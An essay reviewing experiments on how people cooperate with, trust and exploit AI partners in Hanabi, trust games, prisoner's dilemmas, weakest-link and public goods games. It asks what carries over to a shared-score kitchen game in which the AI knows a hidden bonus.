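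The experiment can't show that people dislike learned AIs in general, because it compared only two programs and many participants considered themselves experienced players. SmartBot follows common human conventions, so it may have felt familiar to them. Newcomers who knew no conventions might have found both partners equally odd.

The follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), looked for properties of an AI that predict how people will rate it. The researchers collected publicly available Hanabi programs, had every pair play together, and calculated measures of their behaviour that need no human player. They then had 241 people play with eight of the programs, including one that picked legal moves at random, SmartBot, and several levels of off-belief learning, the method whose first level takes hints at face value.

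Some of the measures from AI-only games, including how varied the AI's actions were and how well it played with other AIs, predicted a person's preferences better than the score the person and the AI reached together. A developer could therefore screen out some unpopular partners before anyone plays with them. However, with eight programs, each measure takes at most eight values, no matter how many people play. One unusual program, such as the random one, can therefore have a large effect on the correlation.

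The follow-up warns that good moves may damage trust if they look irrational, unless the AI explains them first. An AI that knows about a bonus can't easily avoid such moves, because its best action depends on something its partner doesn't know. Siu and colleagues distinguish legible behaviour from predictable behaviour, which matches what the partner expected. An AI that walks straight to the tomatoes can be legible, because its goal is clear, but unpredictable to someone who believes that onion soup pays more. The AI could remove that surprise by telling its partner about the bonus, but not by moving more clearly.

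### Who has access to AI?

Hanabi partners share one score. A larger body of research uses economic games in which each player keeps their own earnings and may gain at the other's expense. In most of these experiments, everyone knows the payoffs, but only some players can use an AI.

In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave one player in some pairs a chatbot to consult and told both players who had it. They analysed data from 484 people in five conditions, three of which used a trust game. In this game, an investor either ends the game at once, which gives both players 10 points, or trusts the dealer, who then either splits 30 points equally or keeps them all. An investor who cares only about points should trust the dealer if the chance of an equal split is above two thirds.

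| Who had the chatbot | Investors who trusted the dealer | Average fairness rating of the game (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 of 48 | 64 |
| The investor | 19 of 50 | 67 |
| The dealer | 28 of 50 | 53 |

Trust did not differ significantly between conditions, but perceived fairness did. People found the game least fair when the dealer, who already made the final decision, had the chatbot. Access to AI also changed what people expected of each other. Among the dealers who got a turn, 82% had predicted trust when nobody had the chatbot, compared with 53% when the investor had it. Only 69 dealers got a turn across the three conditions, so these percentages are rough.

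The other two conditions used a prisoner's dilemma. Players without the chatbot cooperated about equally often whether their partner had it or not (34% and 36%). Players with the chatbot cooperated 28% of the time, compared with 48% for players in the same role when neither player had it. This difference wasn't significant either, but with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The chatbot ran on a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and people followed its suggestions about two thirds of the time.

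Shen and colleagues' players knew exactly who had AI. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) tested the effect of knowing only that others might be using it. In April 2026, the researchers recruited 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool. The main comparison involves 161 of them, none of whom could use AI. The researchers told 81 that nobody in their group could use AI, and told the other 80 that some group members might be using it.

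Each person made decisions in two four-player games. In the public goods game, a player has 20 tokens and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot gives every member 0.4, so the group earns 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In the weakest-link game, a player divides 20 hours between a private project and a shared one. Each private hour earns the player 1, while the shared project earns every member 1.6 times the smallest number of hours anyone put in.

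| | Nobody could use AI | Others might use AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the common pot | 9.53 | 7.39 | 22% |
| Hours on the shared project | 12.62 | 10.40 | 18% |

The paper's figures of 29% and 21% are the same gaps divided by the lower number. Each difference is about 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem, since an ordinary two-sided test on the published averages and spreads gives p-values of roughly 0.07 and 0.05. Atella-Suri and Kube had also predicted that effort in the weakest-link game would rise, because an AI could point out that everyone does best by putting in all 20 hours.

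The payoffs help explain why doubt about others is so damaging in the weakest-link game. A player gives up 1 for each extra hour on the shared project and gets back 1.6 only if all three others work at least as many hours. The extra hour is worthwhile if the chance of that exceeds 1/1.6, or 62.5%. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 86% likely to work that many hours.

People who thought others might use AI expected them to put in 9.4 hours on average, compared with 11.4 in the other group. But when asked how they would respond to each possible level of effort, about 85% in both groups chose to give more when others gave more. The possibility of AI use seems to have lowered people's expectations without reducing their willingness to match a partner's effort. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

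Their uncertainty was reasonable, because chatbots can give opposite advice. Atella-Suri and Kube put the same decisions to two chatbots, 100 times each. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort in 81 cases, and Gemini 3 Fast recommended the maximum in 95. A player who knows that a partner consulted an AI, but not what it advised, can infer little about what the partner will do.

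### When the AI makes the decision

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT could make one player's decision, while that player still received the earnings. The main experiment included 2,905 participants and five games, and used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. The results first appeared in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024).

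Most participants made separate choices for a partner who would decide personally and for a partner whose decision ChatGPT would make. The table shows their average choices.

| Game and choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends money to the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned to a trusting partner, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
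| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All of these differences were significant, but they may have different causes. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperative partner pays 8 instead of 5, so a defector may be distrustful or greedy. In the stag hunt, it pays 5 instead of 8, so a player who wants money should defect only if they think their partner is less than 50% likely to cooperate. The lower cooperation in the stag hunt therefore looks more like distrust. Any such distrust was misplaced, because ChatGPT always cooperated in both games.

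The coordination game is the only one of the five in which both players always receive the same amount. Each player picks one of five planets, and both earn 5 if they match and 2 if they don't. Most people chose Earth. They chose it less often when ChatGPT was deciding, presumably because they were less sure what it would pick. Their doubt was justified, since ChatGPT rarely chose Earth. Its involvement lowered average earnings in this game but raised them in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because it cooperated steadily in those games.

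In Dvorak and colleagues' study, participants who didn't know whether ChatGPT would decide behaved much as they did with a person. This seems to conflict with the results from Bonn, where the mere possibility of AI use was enough to reduce cooperation. But every participant in Dvorak and colleagues' study took a turn in the role with AI support, while the people in Bonn whose contributions fell had been told that they could not use AI but others might be able to. The unequal rule may have mattered as much as the AI, although the studies also differ in date, games and participants.

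### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

People may exploit an AI because they expect it to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports that, in nine experiments with a human or an AI partner, people cooperated less with the AI even though they expected it to be cooperative. In such a case, people's choices would look like distrust even though a questionnaire about their expectations would record trust.

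Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, recorded both choices and beliefs in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma. They define exploitation as refusing to cooperate while expecting the partner to cooperate. The artificial partner played on behalf of a real person, so exploiting it also took money from that person. In single games, people cooperated about as often with the artificial partner as with a human one. In repeated games, they cooperated less with the artificial partner and were more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate.

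People's habit of exploiting machines seems to depend at least partly on the machines not communicating with them. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 either before every round or only at the start of each repeated game, and one exchange of messages was enough to sustain cooperation.

### What survives a shared score?

None of this transfers directly to a hidden bonus in a game with a shared score, because sharing the score removes much of the conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma from Dvorak and colleagues' study, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 8 while the cooperator gets 1. If both players instead received the total, two cooperators would get 10 each, a cooperator and a defector would get 9 each, and two defectors would get 6 each. Cooperating would then be better whatever the partner did, so a player would gain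 nothing by exploiting the other.

The same calculation for the other games shows how likely others must be to cooperate before a player should cooperate too. It assumes that players care only about their own payoff in a single round.

| Game | Each player keeps their own earnings | Everyone receives the total |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | Never worth it | Always worth it |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Never worth it | Always worth it |
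| Weakest-link game | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| Stag hunt | 50% | 16.7% |

(For the weakest-link game, the figure is the chance that all the others go at least as high.) Sharing the score removes the temptation to free-ride or exploit. Doubt about what others will do remains, but it does less harm. The coordination game doesn't change, because its players already receive equal amounts. The findings about uncertainty, such as the drop in people choosing Earth and perhaps part of the drop in effort in Bonn, are therefore the most likely to carry over, and the findings about exploitation are the least likely.

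Even in a shared-score game, players don't share the effort. Both cooks receive the same points, but only one has to walk to the far dispenser. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a team-production experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) in which adding an automated co-worker could lower people's effort and trust and make the team perform worse, even when the machine did the job better than human workers. A human who believes that the AI knows best might likewise leave the thinking to it and pay less attention to the moves it makes to convey information.

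The two settings also differ in what the human doesn't know. Players in the economic games knew every payoff but not how their partner would decide, while the human in the hidden-bonus kitchen doesn't know one of the payoffs. A person in Bonn who heard that others might use AI had reason to be suspicious before the game began, but an unaware cook has none until the AI does something odd. Most of the economic games were also played once, without feedback, so nobody could learn that ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt. A cook watches the AI for hundreds of steps and can revise a first impression.

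### After the secret comes out

None of these studies revealed an AI's private information after a game and compared people's trust before and after the reveal. Shen and colleagues told players at the start who had the chatbot. Siu and colleagues asked about trust after every game, but their AIs had no secrets beyond the usual hidden cards. Hong and colleagues' kitchen game did include a real secret, but they did not ask participants about trust.

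It is hard to guess whether people would trust an AI partner more or less after learning what it knew. A cook who learns that tomato soup was worth double might decide that the AI had been competent all along and that its blocking made sense. The same cook might resent having played the whole game without knowing this. If confidence in the AI's skill rose by one point on a seven-point scale and confidence in its openness fell by one, a single question about trust could show no change. The cook's behavior in the next game, when the AI again headed somewhere unexpected, would be more informative.

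*The Impact of AI on Team Cooperation* (Huang, Long and Pi, 2026), a registered trial, comes closer to a shared-score game than most of the economic experiments. It uses Guandan, a Chinese card game in which two partners play against another pair. Partners win or lose together but can't see each other's cards, so each has private information that matters to both. The plan is for 400 people to play a test round and two formal rounds. Before the formal rounds, some keep their teammate, some get another human, and some get an AI. Within each group, some learn how well their teammate did in the test round. The outcomes include trust, communication, strategy, blame, and who wins.

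The registry entry gives dates in 2025 and marks the trial as completed, but it marks the intervention as unfinished and lists no results. The trial could show whether evidence of an AI's skill makes people more willing to trust it as a teammate, but not how they react to learning that the AI had known a rule they didn't, because all four players in Guandan know the same rules.
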